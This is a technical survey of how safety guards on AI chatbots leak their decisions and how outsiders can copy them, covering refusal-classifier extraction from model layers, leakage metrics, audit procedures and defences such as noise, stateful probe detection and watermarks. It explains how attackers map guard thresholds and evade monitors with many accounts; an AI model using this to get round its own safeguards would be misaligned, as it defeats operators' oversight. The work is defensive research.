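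The method finds only known kinds of hacking, because it needs about 100 to 500 hacked examples to start. It also runs after the developer has paid to train the flawed model. An outsider with the same samples could complete the diagnosis but not the repair, because the repair changes the main model's weights.

### Reading the refusal decision from a model's layers

A person who holds the weights can look for the refusal decision itself instead of the reward. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect a safety-trained model to contain one. If the training method meets the paper's "alignment consistency" condition, a classifier built from the trained model's own answer probabilities correctly labels every prompt as safe or unsafe. The theorem describes the ideal end point of training, which real models only approach.

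In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such a classifier from four open-weight chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Qwen 2.5, Gemma and Granite). They kept only the first part of each model's stack of layers, took its output for the prompt's last token, and trained a single linear layer to predict whether the full model would refuse. They used the full model's decisions as labels, including its mistakes.

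The extracted classifiers predicted refusals with an F1 above 0.8 for all four models, using as little as 20% of the layers. Prompts from an unfamiliar dataset were harder to classify. Gemma's classifier needed about half the layers to reach an F1 of 0.9 on them, compared with 20% on the dataset it was trained on. In tests with deliberately altered prompts, errors carried over between the extracted classifiers and the full models.

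An F1 of 80% is weaker evidence than it seems, because simple baselines can score higher. On a dataset of borderline prompts, Llama 2 refused 707 of 1,000, including 208 of the 500 safe ones. A classifier that always predicted a refusal would have an F1 of 83% on that dataset. A perfect detector of unsafe prompts would also score 83%, without any information about Llama 2's mistakes. On an easier dataset, where Gemma made 31 mistakes in 1,040 prompts, the same detector would score 97%. Only a score clearly above these baselines shows that a classifier has learned the model's own decision.

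*Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* found that even plain language models recognise unsafe prompts and may still answer them. Their judgement of safety seems easy to find, because Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, locate it along one direction in a model's activations, which a linear layer can pick out.

Defenders can use the same information to build guards that need little compute, such as the linear probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) trained a simple classifier on the activations of selected neurons and used it to reject unsafe answers. *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but* proposes a small detector that sends only unsafe prompts to a more cautious model, so that other users still get the original model's full quality.

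Such classifiers may need retraining whenever the main model changes. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, a shift of about one degree in the direction of the internal representations reduced a safety classifier's AUC from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, so an operator who monitored confidence could easily miss the failure. An outsider's classifier may likewise stop matching the product after an update.

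### What access each method requires

| Method | Access to the trained model | Access to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate trained on visible refusals | Outputs | None |
| Beigi and colleagues | Outputs | Outputs |
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Outputs | Outputs and weights |
| Reward relation, computed directly | Token probabilities | Token probabilities |
| Noirot Ferrand and colleagues | Weights | None |

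Only the first method works on a typical commercial chatbot using only its outputs, and it copies visible decisions without recovering a reward. The next three need the starting model, which companies with closed products seldom release. The last applies to open-weight and stolen models.

An outsider could substitute a similar public model, but the recovered reward would include every difference between the stand-in and the real starting model. In the two-answer example, if the stand-in refuses with a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the calculation gives a reward difference of 0.277, twice the true value. If it refuses with a probability of 0.8, the calculated difference is zero.

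A filter in front of the model causes another error. Its stock message would appear among the trained model's answers but never among the starting model's, so the scoring network would score the message as if training had strongly rewarded it. Commercial developers may also train in several rounds with different rewards, and the recovered score would then combine all of them. The experiments on recovering rewards used known reward models and no outside filter, so they don't show how well the methods would work on a commercial product with these features.

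A developer can make recovery harder by keeping the starting model and the token probabilities private. Customers then lose a useful measure of the model's uncertainty, and independent auditors lose the material they would need to look for reward hacking. If the developer has already published the weights of both the starting model and the trained model, withholding weights from later releases protects only the later models.

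## Measuring how much a guard leaks

An operator can measure its own guard's leaks more reliably than an outsider can, because its private logs record which messages the guard blocked. The operator can guess those decisions from what an outsider would see and then check the guesses against the logs. But the usual ways of scoring the guesses can make a leak look much smaller or larger than it is.

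### Information per decision

The earlier formula for the information in a verdict on a random message also covers an observer who expects a block with probability q:

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits

When q = 0.5, both terms are 0.5, so a guard that blocks half of the messages reveals at most 1 bit per message, the highest limit for any q. When q = 0.01, the terms are 0.0664 and 0.0144, so a guard that blocks 1% of messages reveals at most about 0.081 bits per message. Either guard reveals less to an observer who can already predict some of its blocks.

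The second limit applies only to messages drawn at random from the traffic that produced the 1% rate. An observer who chooses the messages can learn much faster. Suppose a mail guard blocks attachments above a secret size limit, which could be any whole number of megabytes from 1 to 1,024. If the observer always tests the middle of the remaining range, the guard is equally likely to block or allow each message. Each decision then reveals one bit, and ten messages are enough to find the limit (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If the guard blocks 1% of ordinary mail, an observer who only watches that mail needs at least 124 messages to gain ten bits. The real number would be much higher, because most attachments are far from the limit.

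In their antivirus study, Yang, Wang and colleagues extracted close to the maximum of one bit per query. They needed an average of 19.2 queries to locate one decisive byte in files of up to 1 MB, and identifying one byte among a million takes about 20 bits.

An operator can calculate H for each account from its block rate. A user whose messages the guard blocks half the time could be learning 12 times as much per message as a user with a 1% block rate. But that user may be a biologist whose ordinary work triggers the guard, so a high H is a reason to look at the account rather than proof of probing.

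These limits assume that the observer sees only whether the guard blocks or allows each message. If the guard also returns one of three equally common categories with every block, the guard that blocks 1% of messages reveals up to 0.097 bits per message, because the category adds 1.58 bits to one message in a hundred. A visible score with 100 possible values could reveal up to 6.6 bits on every message, including those the guard allows.

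### Agreement corrected for chance

The number of bits leaked limits what an observer can learn, but it doesn't show how closely the observer could copy the guard. To measure that, the operator has to train a surrogate and compare its decisions with the guard's. Raw agreement is a poor measure when blocks are rare. If a guard allows 95% of requests, a surrogate that allows every request agrees with it 95% of the time, even though it can't identify any of the requests the guard blocks.

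Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the guard and the copy decided independently, each at its usual block rate. For the copy that always allows, p_e = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Since p_o is also 0.95, κ is 0, whereas perfect agreement would give a κ of 1.

Suppose the guard blocks 50 of 1,000 requests and a trained copy blocks 40, 30 of which the guard also blocks. They disagree on 20 + 10 = 30 requests, so p_o is 0.97. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.914, so κ is (0.97 − 0.914)/(1 − 0.914) = 0.65. The table compares both copies on this test set and on one where the guard blocks half of the requests.

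| Share the guard blocks | Copy | Agreement | Kappa | Guard's blocks that the copy matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Always allows | 95% | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | Trained | 97% | 0.65 | 60% |
| 50% | Always allows | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | Trained | 79% | 0.59 | 60% |

The trained copy is the same in both tests, but its agreement falls by 18 points because the second set contains more of the cases it gets wrong. Agreement rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies also report block rates. Yang, Wang and colleagues tested on a nearly balanced set of 20,095 malicious and 20,084 harmless files. Their average agreement of 97.43% corresponds to a κ of about 0.95, so little of the agreement is due to chance.

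But κ doesn't correct for agreement that arises because both classifiers are accurate. Two unrelated classifiers as accurate as Ali and Eshete's target and copy would still have a κ of 0.78 on a balanced test set, assuming their errors are independent and equally common on harmful and harmless inputs. An operator should therefore also measure how often a baseline classifier trained without the guard's decisions agrees with the guard, and count only the surrogate's agreement beyond the baseline's as evidence of a leak.

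To measure how often a guard is wrong, the operator needs examples with known labels. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents, warns that agreement between a trial policy and the active one doesn't show the error rate of either.

### Results on the cases that matter

The share of the guard's blocks that a copy matches is more informative than overall agreement, but a copy that blocks everything would score 100%. The operator should therefore first set the copy's threshold to give a low false positive rate, so that it blocks, say, 1% of the requests that the guard allows, and then report the share of the guard's blocks that it matches. Using the same false positive rate for every copy makes their scores comparable.

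Measuring a very low false positive rate requires a large test set. At a rate of 0.1%, a set with 950 allowed requests would produce about one false positive, too few to set a threshold reliably. Even if the copy produced no false positives on that set, its true rate could be as high as 0.3%.

Agreement near the boundary shows whether the copy has learned the guard's finer distinctions. The operator can test this with requests that score close to the guard's threshold, which an outsider usually can't select. The test can also use pairs of nearly identical requests, one that the guard blocks and one that it allows. A pair counts only if the copy matches the guard on both, so a copy that ignores the difference gets no credit.

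Yang, Wang and colleagues built copies that matched 97.43% of the antivirus verdicts but found only 85.07% of the regions of bytes on which those verdicts depended. The researchers also checked their training data against ClamAV, whose signatures are public. They could recover the true matching regions for 96.64% of the files, and in 97.39% of those the regions overlapped with the bytes that their queries had identified. Outsiders had no public signatures to check against for the other ten products, but each product's owner could run the same check on its own detection rules.

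### What a given level of agreement costs

An agreement rate means little without the cost of reaching it. That cost includes queries, money, time and accounts, and a limit on one can drive up another. If each account has to wait between messages, then

time = queries × waiting time / number of accounts

Yang, Wang and colleagues needed about eight million queries, which took about 64 hours at an average of 1.91 seconds per file. On a chatbot that accepts one message every ten seconds, one account would take two and a half years to send that many queries, but 100 accounts could finish in nine days. An audit that reports only the number of queries would miss this difference in time, and one that assumes a single account would greatly overstate the protection from the rate limit.

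The operator should report these costs as a curve. The next table shows a possible form, using the learning bound for 20 rules that can each be on or off. It assumes a fee of one cent per message and one message every ten seconds per account.

| Accepted disagreement | Messages | Fees | Time, one account | Time, ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 338 | $3.38 | 56 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 1% | 1,686 | $16.86 | 4.7 hours | 28 minutes |
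| 0.1% | 16,859 | $169 | 2 days | 4.7 hours |
| 0.01% | 168,587 | $1,686 | 20 days | 2 days |

In a real audit, the operator would train surrogates on increasing numbers of messages and replace the first column with measured results, preferably the share of the guard's blocks that the surrogate matches at a fixed false positive rate. The curve should start with the baseline classifier at zero messages. The operator should repeat the training several times at each point, because equally good copies can classify the same message differently.

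Many published results give only one point on the curve, such as the rule matching rate above 0.92 for less than $85 in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*. That doesn't show whether $10 would have bought nearly the same result. Beigi and colleagues' study of recovered rewards is more useful because it shows how little agreement rose after the first 10,000 pairs. RAND's *Model Extraction* rates the difficulty of copying a model as "Low-Moderate", which is too vague to help an operator choose a query limit.

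A measured curve shows how much effort the auditor's method took, and a better method might take less. The audit can therefore prove that a guard leaks but not that it is safe. For a side channel such as timing, the total variation distance limits what any observer could gain from one measurement, but the operator has to estimate that distance from a finite sample.

### An audit step by step

With the guard off, harmful requests reach the main model, so the operator should run the audit on a closed test copy of the product.

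1. Name the observer. Specify whether this is a user, someone who sends mail, a network eavesdropper or another customer on the same hardware, and set the number of accounts and the budget.
2. Record everything that observer can see. For a developer using an API, this includes status codes, headers, token counts, the arrival time of each piece of the reply and the bill. Store the guard's private decisions separately as the answer key.
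3. Send matched inputs with the guard on and off, alternating between the two in the same session.
4. Keep a control system that never has a guard, and analyse it as though it might have one. Any guard that the analysis finds there is a false alarm.
5. Hold out data. Choose the signals and thresholds and train the surrogate on one set of inputs, then report results on another set that doesn't reuse the same templates or senders.
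6. Repeat the test under load, from quiet periods to peak traffic, and while servers join or leave the service.
7. After each fix, test again with an observer who knows how the fix works, and measure what the fix costs ordinary users.

Small leaks are easier to detect with matched inputs, where the same messages are sent with the guard off and on. Suppose 50 of 100 messages get a fast reply with the guard off and 60 do with it on. If the two sets of messages were unrelated, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time. With matched messages, the auditor can also see how many changed. If 12 became fast and two became slow, the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is 1.3%. This calculation is McNemar's test, which ignores inputs that gave the same result both times. *0%, 45%, or 99%* also uses this test for its matched comparisons.

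The same study shows why both tests in a comparison should be run in one session. Its results drifted by up to 10 percentage points between collection dates. For four combinations of model and attack, the researchers had first tested a defence in two ways on different days and found gaps of 33 to 60 points between the results. When they repeated both tests in one campaign, the gaps were 23 to 49 points. The effect was real, but an auditor looking for a five-point leak could easily have mistaken drift for one.

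### Steps that studies often miss

According to *0%, 45%, or 99%*, papers on guards usually report the whole system's refusals and credit them to the guard. Running the same inputs with the guard off shows what the main model would have refused by itself. Counting the guard's stock message in stored replies takes even less work, but the match has to be exact because a search for similar wording would also count the main model's refusals. Without this count, the image-reading guard and the text guard in the earlier picture test would look almost equally good.

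Testing a system without a guard can also change the conclusion. Hackett and Garraghan found that timing sometimes falsely suggested a guard, because malicious prompts can make an unprotected model write shorter replies. Researchers who tested only guarded systems would have counted this effect as successful detection.

Studies more often hold out data. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, for example, kept 400 jailbreak and 800 prompt injection examples for testing. But it scored the results against the datasets' labels, which are the wrong reference for measuring leakage, and holding out inputs doesn't correct that.

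Writing down predictions in advance also protects against reading too much into the data. *0%, 45%, or 99%* examined a defence that checks an answer for harm and, if necessary, writes a new one. The paper's registered prediction was that the harm check would explain most of the difference between two ways of testing the defence. The check had no significant effect in any of the four cases, while the step that writes the new answer explained much of the difference in the two cases where that difference was large.

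Many laboratory tests run on a lightly loaded machine, where rare delays may not appear. *Persona Guardrail* reports how long calls to its guard took on a single accelerator, with a target of 100 ms. The 90th percentile stayed below the target at every load tested, but the 99th percentile crossed it at 30 queries per second. At that rate, if one call in a hundred is slow, a slow reply occurs about every three seconds. An average would hide these replies, but an observer might learn from them if certain kinds of message cause them. Load can also create a leak that doesn't exist at other times, as Sun and Xiao found when a second server came back into use.

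Testing a fix only against the old attack is a familiar mistake in machine learning security. *0%, 45%, or 99%* cites 2018 work by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showing that a family of defences had seemed robust only because the tests were flawed. It also cites later work that required testers to adapt the attack to the defence. For example, random delays hinder an observer who compares average reply times far more than one who knows about the delays and looks for the fastest reply.

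The audit must also include harmless requests, because a guard that blocks almost everything leaks little and looks very safe. On Google's Gemini models, the defence with the best safety score in *0%, 45%, or 99%* refused 74% to 100% of matched harmless requests.

### Official guidance from 2025 and 2026

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025) recommends that developers check whether a model's outputs let users reverse engineer its non-public aspects or its training data. The government intended the code as the basis for an international standard. The European standards body ETSI adopted the same recommendation in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (December 2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the ETSI standard.

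The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and most of the provisions closest to a leakage audit are recommendations.

| What developers or operators are to do | Status |
|---|---|
| Test released models and systems as part of a security assessment | Requirement |
| Limit attacks through an API, for example with rate limits | Requirement |
| Log the actions of users and the system | Requirement |
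| Check whether outputs allow reverse engineering | Recommendation |
| Use independent security testers with relevant skills | Recommendation |
| Test again after a major update, as for a new model | Recommendation |

The standard doesn't name a measure of leakage or a pass mark, though it refers to a separate specification for assessing whether a system conforms. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), written for an earlier version of the standard, gives more detail. It warns that users can compare outputs with a planned series of inputs and build surrogates, which it calls "shadow models". For a fraud detector, it suggests looking for scores that reveal which features matter and replacing those scores with broad risk levels. For a chatbot, it suggests checking whether replies reveal the prompt template or the system's configuration.

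None of the guide's examples for this provision covers response times, shared caches or the difference between a block and a refusal. The provision refers only to "model outputs", and a delay or a bounced email wouldn't usually count as one. An isolated guard's output goes to the main system, so a developer could follow the recommendation for the chatbot without testing what the chatbot reveals about its guard. The standard's broader requirement to analyse threats could include such leaks, but its examples are data poisoning, model inversion (inferring sensitive training data from a model's outputs) and membership inference.

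The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Extraction Defence Testing* comes closer to a full audit of copying. It describes simulating an attempt to copy a model, measuring how much of the model's function the copy reproduces, and checking whether the defences make the service worse for legitimate users. The defences it proposes to test include query limits and deliberately altered outputs.

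## Defences that apply to every route, and what they cost

Matching delays, separate caches and uniform replies each close one route to a guard model, but none of them hides whether the guard let a message through. An outsider can still collect those decisions and train a copy of the guard on them. Other defences make each decision less informative, make decisions harder to collect, or help the owner prove copying afterwards.

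### Fewer details and later consequences

The easiest defence is to return only a decision, without a score or category. How much this helps depends on what the outsider is copying. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries to copy some models without scores. *QUEEN* (2024), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, reports a much smaller effect. In one set of tests, copies scored 87.42% when the original returned full scores, 86.77% when it rounded them and 83.78% when it returned only a label. In another set, removing the scores lowered the result by 0.2 points. The two findings are compatible because each score gives an exact equation for a simple formula, whereas a neural network can learn most of the task from a large number of labels.

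QUEEN's method, which distorts the scores on the most revealing queries, cut the copies' result to 10% in both sets. It can't be applied to a guard that returns only "allow" or "block", because there is no score to distort. *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes a similar limit for language models, since most services return only text and have little room to alter it without lowering its quality. Hiding scores also harms customers whose own systems use them, as some of Proofpoint's customers' systems did.

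Delayed enforcement makes it harder for an outsider to tell which input caused a consequence. For example, a service can let a suspicious account continue and close it with others at the end of the week. If the account sent 100 messages, an immediate decision on each could have given the outsider up to 100 bits. The closure gives at most one bit and doesn't show which message caused it. Identifying the cause among 100 possibilities takes at least seven such outcomes (2⁷ = 128), and each takes another week or another account.

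Delaying enforcement lets the harm continue. A spammer who sends 10,000 messages an hour delivers 240,000 during a one-day delay. Delay therefore suits penalties such as closing an account, but not blocking answers when a single one could be dangerous. It also honest users, because someone who loses an account on Friday over a message from Monday may not know what to change. The figures above are only counts of possible outcomes, and published tests of delayed enforcement against copying are hard to find.

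### Random errors

A guard can also give some wrong decisions on purpose. Suppose each reply is independently wrong with probability 0.2. An outsider who sends the same message 15 times and takes the majority is wrong only if at least eight replies are wrong:

Σ C(15, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(15−k) ≈ 0.004, for k from 8 to 15

That is 0.4%. Honest users send a message once and get the wrong decision 20% of the time. If ten of 1,000 messages are harmful, this noise lets two harmful ones through and blocks 198 harmless ones.

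*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that repetition defeats any such scheme in which every reply is more likely to be right than wrong. In its experiments, copying a linear classifier with 64 features took 900 queries, or 9 cents at Amazon's rate at the time. With 40% of the labels wrong, it took 36,546 queries, or $3.65. A reply that is wrong with probability ρ carries at most 1 − H(ρ) bits, where H is the binary entropy. That is 0.28 bits for ρ = 0.2 and 0.029 bits for ρ = 0.4. An outsider who would gain a full bit per query without noise would therefore need at least 34 times as many queries at 40% noise, and the experiment needed 41 times as many.

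Fresh randomness also helps a sender who tries again. If a guard catches a harmful message 80% of the time, it has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of catching ten identical attempts in a row. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues tested this in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), using an image classifier that takes a vote over many noisy copies of each picture. The version with fresh noise was less robust to repeated attempts than the version with fixed noise at every setting they tried.

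A guard should therefore fix its randomness for each input, which it can do by computing the random choice from the message and a secret key. The same message then always gets the same decision, so 15 repeats reveal no more than one. Near-copies weaken this protection because changing a word produces a new random choice. If the guard would normally treat 15 variants alike, the majority decision across them is again wrong only 0.4% of the time. The tests in *QUEEN* include attackers who average the results for altered versions of an image in this way. An operator can compute the random choice from a fingerprint that ignores small changes, but a looser rewording may still produce a new choice. The fingerprint also prevents honest users from getting a wrongly blocked message through by rewording it slightly.

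Randomness does less damage when it affects only borderline cases. *Exploring Connections* describes a scheme by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues that answers each query with a classifier drawn at random from a set of accurate ones. The classifiers mostly agree on clear cases, so users notice little. Across 15 datasets, the scheme typically made the errors of copies about ten times as large. In later tests, the most efficient copying methods failed against it, but simpler ones that learn from random examples still worked.

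*Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) also found that randomness made spam and network intrusion classifiers more robust. Lucas and colleagues found a partial exception to their own advice. One defence that cleans images before classifying them kept 88% accuracy under attack with fresh noise, but only 67% with a single fixed pattern. Alternating between three fixed patterns restored accuracy to 88%, so a defence may need only a little variety.

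Noise can also depend on the account. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) adds little noise at first, then increases it steeply once the estimated amount of copying reaches a critical level. A legitimate customer with heavy traffic may therefore get the worst service. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) warns more generally that developers have to tune such noise carefully to avoid spoiling normal use.

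### Detecting and limiting probes

Detectors that look for long series of similar queries differ in which queries they compare. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, compares queries within each account. Its detector converts each query into a list of numbers, stores it and measures how far each new query is from the nearest earlier ones. *Blacklight* (2020) compares fingerprints of parts of each query across all accounts, which catches more attackers but can reveal other users' queries.

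A boundary detector uses the guard's scores, which the outsider can't see. If the guard blocks at 0.5 and ordinary accounts seldom score near that value, an account with 40 of its 100 messages scoring between 0.45 and 0.55 is probably looking for the threshold.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, also use the order of the scores to detect attacks. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier results, so the scores are related over time. Frames from a security camera may be as similar to each other as an attacker's queries, but their scores don't follow this pattern. In the main tests, the detector found all the attack sequences with a false positive rate of at most 6%. Another leading detector found 97% of them with a false positive rate of 42%. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful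 Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), *Blacklight* cut the success rate of leading attacks to as little as 0%. Attackers who adapt to such detectors have since defeated published versions, including *Blacklight*.

At a 6% false positive rate, the detector would flag about 60,000 honest users if it judged each of a million accounts once, so staff would have to review the flags before closing any accounts.

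These detectors also look for the wrong pattern if the outsider is training a copy, because that requires varied messages. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences against copying language models. Two query detectors recognised a method that generated its questions from templates and follow-ups, but they could barely tell normal traffic from a method that used a fixed pool of ordinary prompts.

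A limit on blocks can be more effective than a limit on messages. Suppose a service closes an account at its third block and allows it at most 1,000 messages. An attacker can then learn only which of the 1,000 messages were blocked, up to a total of three. There are about 167 million such patterns, so the account can reveal at most about 27 bits, compared with 1,000 bits if the number of blocks were unlimited. The limit harms people whose honest work often triggers the guard, such as a biologist, who could reach the third block in an afternoon.

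### One person with many accounts

Fifty accounts raise that limit from 27 bits to about 1,400. Large copying campaigns already use far more accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports Anthropic's allegation that three companies generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that two well-known earlier detectors assume each account is either wholly legitimate or wholly hostile.

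*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested whether a provider can find a coordinated group of accounts from their queries alone, when payment and network data don't link them. The monitor summarises each account's topics, compares them with the previous four weeks of traffic and looks for accounts that deviate in the same direction. Khilar inserted 50 hostile accounts into real chatbot traffic. Together they sent about 1,640 queries a week, and none sent more than a typical user.

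In every week of the final test, the most robust version caught campaigns that used questions from a mathematics dataset. When ordinary prompts made up half of the queries, it caught them in 50% to 96% of weeks, depending on the set-up. False alarms occurred in up to about 2% of weeks, twice the intended rate. Detectors that examined each account separately had caught almost nothing in earlier tests.

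The main obstacle is that honest users also act in groups, for example when a whole class asks about the same homework. Suppose harmless groups that look exactly like the campaign appear in a share π of weeks. Any monitor with a false alarm rate of α can then catch the campaign in at most α/π of weeks. With α = 1% and π = 5%, the limit is 20%.

Several results suggest that detection would work less well on a live service than in the test. Hostile accounts made up 14% to 50% of those observed, and when the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. When a campaign grew slowly, it contaminated the history used for comparison and cut the best detector's success from 98% to 32%. The hardest case may be a reseller that forwards real customers' requests. Khilar cites one, reported by Anthropic, that sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380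 accounts. That is about six requests per account per day, too few for any tolerable rate limit to stop.

Avoiding detection reduced the attacker's gains. Khilar trained a small model on the answers from each campaign and measured its improvement in mathematics. Campaigns that escaped every detector produced at most 42% as much improvement as an easily detectable one. This result comes from one small model and one benchmark. Even early detection came after most of the improvement. By the end of the first week, a detectable campaign had already gained 8.8 points, compared with 10.4 after 3,000 queries.

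Copying a guard may take fewer queries than copying a chatbot, so it could be harder to catch. A coarse copy of 20 simple rules was made with 338 examples, which is about seven per account if they are spread over 50 accounts. Khilar's monitor ignores accounts with fewer than ten queries a week.

### Several guards, and guards that change

*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* proposes three countermeasures but doesn't evaluate them. Operators would monitor requests and replies for signs of probing, withhold replies to suspicious requests or make them less precise, and keep changing the guard's policy so that an attacker's copy never converges. Khilar's results give some indication of how well monitoring can work. There is less evidence on changing the guard's policy, and it is not very encouraging.

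Copies of antivirus products still agreed with the originals on 95.9% of files after seven months of updates, although the files tested were old. Outsiders can also switch when a model changes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that one of the three companies redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

Changing a guard without changing its policy has a limited effect on how well an attacker's copy predicts its verdicts. Suppose the old and new guards are each wrong on 3% of messages. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the guards disagree only when one of them is wrong, which happens on at most 6% of messages. A copy that matched the old guard on 97% of messages must therefore match the new one on at least 91%. To make the copy much less accurate, the operator has to change the policy or accept more mistakes.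 Changing only the guard can still matter for the small share of messages near the boundary between verdicts, where an attacker would most want to rely on the copy.

Using several guards has clearer benefits for accuracy. The table is based on three hypothetical guards that each catch 90% of harmful messages and wrongly block 1% of harmless ones, with each guard's mistakes independent of the others'.

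| Rule | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One guard decides | 90% | 1% |
| Any of the three can block | 99.9% | 2.97% |
| At least two must block | 97.2% | 0.03% |

Combining several guard models helps less in practice than it would if their errors were independent, because guards trained on similar data share mistakes. Running three guards also costs more than running one. The combination doesn't necessarily prevent copying either, since attackers still see a single decision that they can train a surrogate to imitate. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) reports that attackers can reverse-engineer a group of classifiers that decide by majority vote.

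Choosing one of the three guards at random for every message would help senders who keep retrying. If one guard misses a harmful message, ten attempts have a 98.3% chance of reaching that guard at least once (1 − (2/3)¹⁰). The choice should therefore depend on the message and a secret key.

### Proving that someone made a copy

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's outputs that a copy trained on them may inherit. A guard that gives only verdicts has to put the pattern in the verdicts. It could block a few harmless messages, chosen with a secret key, and keep a list of them. Suppose an outsider's queries included 20 such messages, and an unrelated model would have a 5% chance of blocking each one. If a suspect model blocks at least eight of them, the probability of that happening by chance is about three in a million.

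Marking a message provides evidence, but the user who sent it gets a wrong decision. Marking fewer messages protects users but weakens the evidence. If the guard marks one message in 1,000, an outsider who collects 4,000 examples will have about four marked ones.

Dataset inference avoids this drawback. A model tends to treat its training examples differently from new ones, for example by classifying them with more confidence, and a copy may inherit some of this behaviour. The owner tests whether a suspect model treats the guard's private training examples differently from similar examples the guard wasn't trained on. But if two companies trained on the same public data, the test could wrongly identify one company's model as a copy of the other's. The owner may also have to show private messages to whoever judges the dispute.

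Liu and colleagues tested related methods on language models, with weak results. They trained copies on answers watermarked with three different schemes, and the watermarks didn't consistently survive in the copies. One scheme often left no detectable trace, and for another the evidence sometimes supported the wrong conclusion. A separate check, which compares a suspect model's answers with the original's, didn't reliably rank copies above unrelated models. Rewriting the answers before training weakened one watermark, but one form of rewriting also cut the copy's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6%.

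All these methods require access to the suspect model. They may help against a competitor who sells a copied guard, but they don't help against an outsider who keeps the copy on a private computer and uses it to choose messages to send to the original.

### Should the guard's design be secret?

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the whole system except the key. By the same principle, a guard should stay strong when outsiders know its design. Debenedetti and colleagues take this view of filters in general, and their test on Copilot worked without knowing precisely how the filter operated. Secrecy is weakest when a company uses a public guard, since Yang, Wu and colleagues identified the guard in every system they built.

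Openness also lets other people find and repair flaws. Feng and colleagues needed the weights to repair guards that treated refusal wording as a sign of safety. ClamAV, whose signatures are public, made fewer errors than the average product in the antivirus study, though the comparison doesn't show how it would fare against someone who had studied its signatures.

The same study provides the best evidence that secrecy helps. The researchers needed millions of queries to find the bytes that decided the products' verdicts, whereas anyone can look up ClamAV's signatures. They succeeded despite the secrecy, but the extra queries give a monitor more chances to notice an attack.

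A guard has no exact equivalent of a cipher's key. An operator can replace a key in a moment, but a guard's weights take much longer to retrain and contain the policy itself. The detector by Lee and colleagues shows a workable way to divide public from secret parts. They published its design and keep secret only the random values that determine how it compares queries. An operator can do the same with thresholds, keys and watermark lists, and test the guard as if outsiders knew everything else. Keeping the rest secret then delays attackers, but the operator doesn't count it as part of the guard's strength.

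### Reasons, appeals and outside testers

When a guard blocks someone's content, that person needs to know why, and the law sometimes entitles them to an explanation. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they restrict content for being illegal or breaking their terms. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, its legal or contractual ground, any use of automated tools and how to challenge it. Article 20 also requires online platforms above a certain size to handle complaints, without leaving the decisions on them to automated tools alone.

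The duty applies to content that users supply, so it clearly covers a guard that removes a post from a social network. It is less clear whether the duty covers a chatbot's blocked answer. The Act exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, so a platform doesn't have to explain its filter to spammers.

Stating the ground for each block, as the law requires, leaks little information in ordinary traffic. If a service has 16 equally common grounds, naming one adds four bits to what a block reveals. That averages 0.04 bits per message if the guard blocks 1% of messages, but two bits per message for an account whose messages it blocks half the time. The requirement therefore leaks most to accounts that a monitor should already be watching.

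Detailed explanations carry more risk. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023) shows that explanations of how individual features affected a decision can help outsiders copy a model. Adding enough noise to prevent this damaged the explanations more than it hindered the copying. A service can avoid the problem by naming the rule and the offending passage but withholding the score and feature weights, which a person handling the appeal can still see.

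Independent testers need more than a statement of reasons, and defences against copying hinder their work. When Khilar simulated a harmless evaluation of a chatbot from ten accounts, the most robust monitor raised an alarm in every week of the final test. Khilar also simulated slowing a suspicious group at random times to see whether its work moved to other accounts. This caught every campaign that reassigned its work, but flagged harmless teams with backup accounts in 82% to 98% of runs. Testers also can't easily tell a flaw from an unlucky draw when decisions are random, which is partly why Lucas and colleagues recommend fixed randomness.

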